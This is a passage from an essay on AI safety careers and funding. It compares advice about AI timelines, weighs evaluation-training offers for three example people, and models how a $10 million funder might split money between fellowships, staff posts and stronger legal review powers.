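Karnofsky's advice has changed as the field has grown. In his 2023 list, he assumed a chance of more than 10% that AI would automate scientific progress within about 15 years. He described safety standards and audits as work at an early stage that could one day employ many people, and he advised readers who lacked a good fit to build skills elsewhere and keep their options open. By 2025 he was telling most people to look for organisations with openings, choose one where they expected to thrive, and take the job. That advice depends less on a particular forecast, because someone in a useful job contributes whether AI research is automated in two years or twenty.

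*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research group Forethought, disputes the common belief that people can do the most good in the shortest timelines. It compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that, if AI does not take over, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, mainly because a slower transition makes an extreme concentration of power less likely. At the top of that range, reducing the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would do as much good as reducing it by 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

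Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now may well meet that standard and should focus on short timelines. It thinks funders should focus more on medium timelines, since money is hard to spend well when there is no time to train anyone. These are rough estimates that depend on contestable views about China and power. They also concern a community with tens of billions of dollars to spend, so they may not apply to a foundation with $10 million.

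*Policy career planning* puts more weight on speed. It treats the next one to four years as critical and says that a six-year PhD "seems insane" on that assumption. It disagrees with Todd mainly about how quickly a beginner can become useful. There is little reason to spend ten years preparing if 12 months is enough, but a beginner who needs ten years to gain influence will be too late unless the timeline is slower.

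A commenter on *Broad timelines* expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if timelines turn out long, but expects work aimed at long timelines to be less useful if they turn out short. Under this uncertainty, that would favor work aimed at short timelines. This seems right for an evaluation job, which teaches skills that are useful later, but it doesn't justify dropping out of a degree that most later employers will require.

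### Three people deciding

The same training offer looks very different to people at different stages. The times in the table are estimates.

| | Mid-career biosecurity specialist | Machine-learning engineer, five years' experience | Undergraduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role access | Good for roles covering biological risk | Good for execution jobs, uncertain for senior ones | Poor for several years |
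| Likely influence | Possibly high, since few people know both fields | Low at first, higher if they come to design tests | Low until perhaps 2030 |
| Time to readiness | About six months | Three months to a first job, one to three years to a senior one | Three to six years |
| Fallback value | Strong | Moderate, since AI threatens similar jobs | Depends on the degree |
| Deciding premise | The roles have influence | People can learn the skill in time | The roles last long enough |

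The biosecurity specialist can move into AI risk work quickly. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, added a ten-week biosecurity track in autumn 2026, with a stipend of $5,000 a month. But the specialist may have to give up other valuable work. Karnofsky's 2025 list includes developing and stockpiling better masks and protective equipment, which would help in a pandemic whether or not AI had contributed to it. A specialist who already does such work should leave it only for a role whose findings are likely to change a decision. Advising a government that can delay a release might qualify, while grading plans for a company that has already decided to launch probably would not. If the role's influence is unclear, the specialist could test it through a secondment or part-time advising without giving up the current job.

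The engineer has less to lose by moving and should probably apply for evaluation jobs now. Todd thinks people can move into AI safety within months by reading, talking to people in the field, applying widely and producing a sample of real work. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* is an account by someone who expected to need years but found a job three months after leaving engineering. That was one person in 2023, and Todd warns that many of these jobs are very competitive. Someone who gets no offers could spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere and try again.

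For this engineer, an evaluation job is better than other technical safety work mainly if they learn to judge risk well there. Otherwise they will have spent those years on the tasks AI is taking over fastest. Before accepting, they could ask whether junior staff write their own assessment of a model before seeing the lead reviewer's. An engineer who mostly enjoys building things, or whose predictions do not improve after a year, would probably do more good working on alignment research or evaluation tools.

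The undergraduate faces the most competition. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 126 of the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026 received offers (5.7%). The technical governance track made offers to 20 of 373 applicants, and the policy and strategy track to 17 of 445. These offers are for research training rather than senior jobs.

Selection can also be erratic, so a single rejection is weak evidence about someone's ability. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), yeedrag describes spending 22 hours on a MATS application without getting an offer. SPAR, another mentoring programme, accepted about 18% of applicants. It first rejected yeedrag from every project, then offered yeedrag a place after two mentors asked what had happened.

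Forecasts matter far more to the undergraduate than the choice of course. A five-year route will probably end too late if the median forecast is two years away, but not if it is 14 years away. Todd's advice to plan for medium timelines makes sense, but following it doesn't require choosing a whole degree for the sake of one small profession. Qureshi's summary of the interview lists messy real-world judgment, social skills and management among the abilities Todd expects to gain value as AI advances. A degree in biology or computer security, plus a short summer fellowship, would prepare the student well for evaluation work while keeping other jobs open in case the field doesn't grow.

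### A funder with $10 million

A short fellowship is fairly expensive. For the 12-week programme that starts in January 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and a computing budget of up to $8,000 a month on non-technical tracks or $16,000 on technical ones. A fellow who uses the full budget would cost about $39,000 on a non-technical track or $60,000 on a technical one, not counting housing, meals, travel and staff. If each fellow cost $50,000, $10 million would train 200 people.

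If about 20 senior posts open each year, as in the earlier projection, those 200 people will compete for 40 openings over two years. Assuming for now that nobody else applies and that all the trainees are good enough to hire, 40 trainees would be enough to fill the posts. Training the other 160 would only let employers pick the best fifth instead of hiring everyone trained.

Having more trainees to choose from has some value, but that value rises more slowly than the cost. The table shows how far the average person hired is above the average trainee, in standard deviations, assuming that ability follows a bell curve. (A candidate one standard deviation above average is better than about 84% of the group.) The last column also assumes that employers' ratings have a correlation of only 0.3 with true ability, which is plausible for a skill this hard to test.

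| Trainees | Total cost | Cost per post filled | Advantage with perfect selection | With realistic selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $2 million | $50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | $4 million | $100,000 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 160 | $8 million | $200,000 | 1.27 | 0.38 |
| 200 | $10 million | $250,000 | 1.40 | 0.42 |

Expanding from 40 trainees to 80 costs $2 million and adds 0.24 in the last column, while expanding from 160 to 200 costs the same and adds 0.04. In practice the returns would be lower, because existing staff and outsiders would also apply for the posts. If equally good candidates would have filled three-quarters of the posts anyway, only ten of the 40 benefit from the programme, at a cost of $1 million each.

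The 160 unsuccessful trainees would also spend a combined 37 years or so of working time on the course. Much of that time might still be useful, since most former fellows who answered a 2025 survey by MATS were working in AI safety. But people with good careers were more likely to respond, and the survey didn't measure how many held senior evaluation roles.

The survey also asked how the fellowship had helped. Better skills got 32 mentions, a stronger résumé 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. If a résumé or reference helps a fellow get a job but doesn't help the employer choose a better candidate, the funder has paid to change who is hired without improving the work.

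With so many trainees for each opening, funding posts does more than funding another course. At $500,000 per post each year for salary and computing, $10 million would fund five posts for four years. The funder would first need to find an organisation that is short of money rather than people. Todd mentioned METR as one that donors could help, because in May it had about 30 promising projects and enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. But if METR mainly lacks suitable people, as its founder says, five ordinary posts might stay empty even with a grant. More money would help if it let METR outbid AI companies for experienced staff.

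Todd also says organisations surveyed by 80,000 Hours often name operations among their biggest shortages. Hiring a good manager might free more of a senior evaluator's time than training another evaluator would.

The remaining option is to fund work on access and legal powers, so that existing evaluators see more and companies have to respond. The earlier formula allows a rough comparison. If there are 120 evaluations a year, a reviewer finds something others missed in 10% of them, and 20% of those findings change a decision, the result is 2.4 changed decisions a year.

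| Use of $10 million | Assumed effect | Extra changed decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Train 200 people | Reviewers find something in 12% of cases instead of 10% | 0.48 |
| Fund five posts | 20 more evaluations | 0.40 |
| Win stronger powers | Findings change decisions 40% of the time instead of 20% | 2.4 if it succeeds |

On these invented figures, a campaign for stronger powers beats training if the money raises the campaign's chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from one funder in a busy legislature, but it is more plausible for a narrow rule, such as requiring a company to answer an outside review before release. A law might also keep working after the trainees had changed jobs. Training would do better than the table suggests if it improved judgment by more than the assumed fifth, but nobody has yet shown that a programme for evaluators can do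 that.

The value of each investment also depends on the others. If findings changed decisions twice as often, the same improvement in reviewers' skill would change 0.96 decisions a year instead of 0.48. Better evaluators are therefore most valuable where companies must listen to them, and giving evaluators stronger powers achieves little without competent people to use them.

A funder could sometimes get access without a new law by offering to pay for an outside review, on condition that the developer shares raw results before release and replies to the findings in writing. If the developer refused, the funder could spend the money elsewhere.
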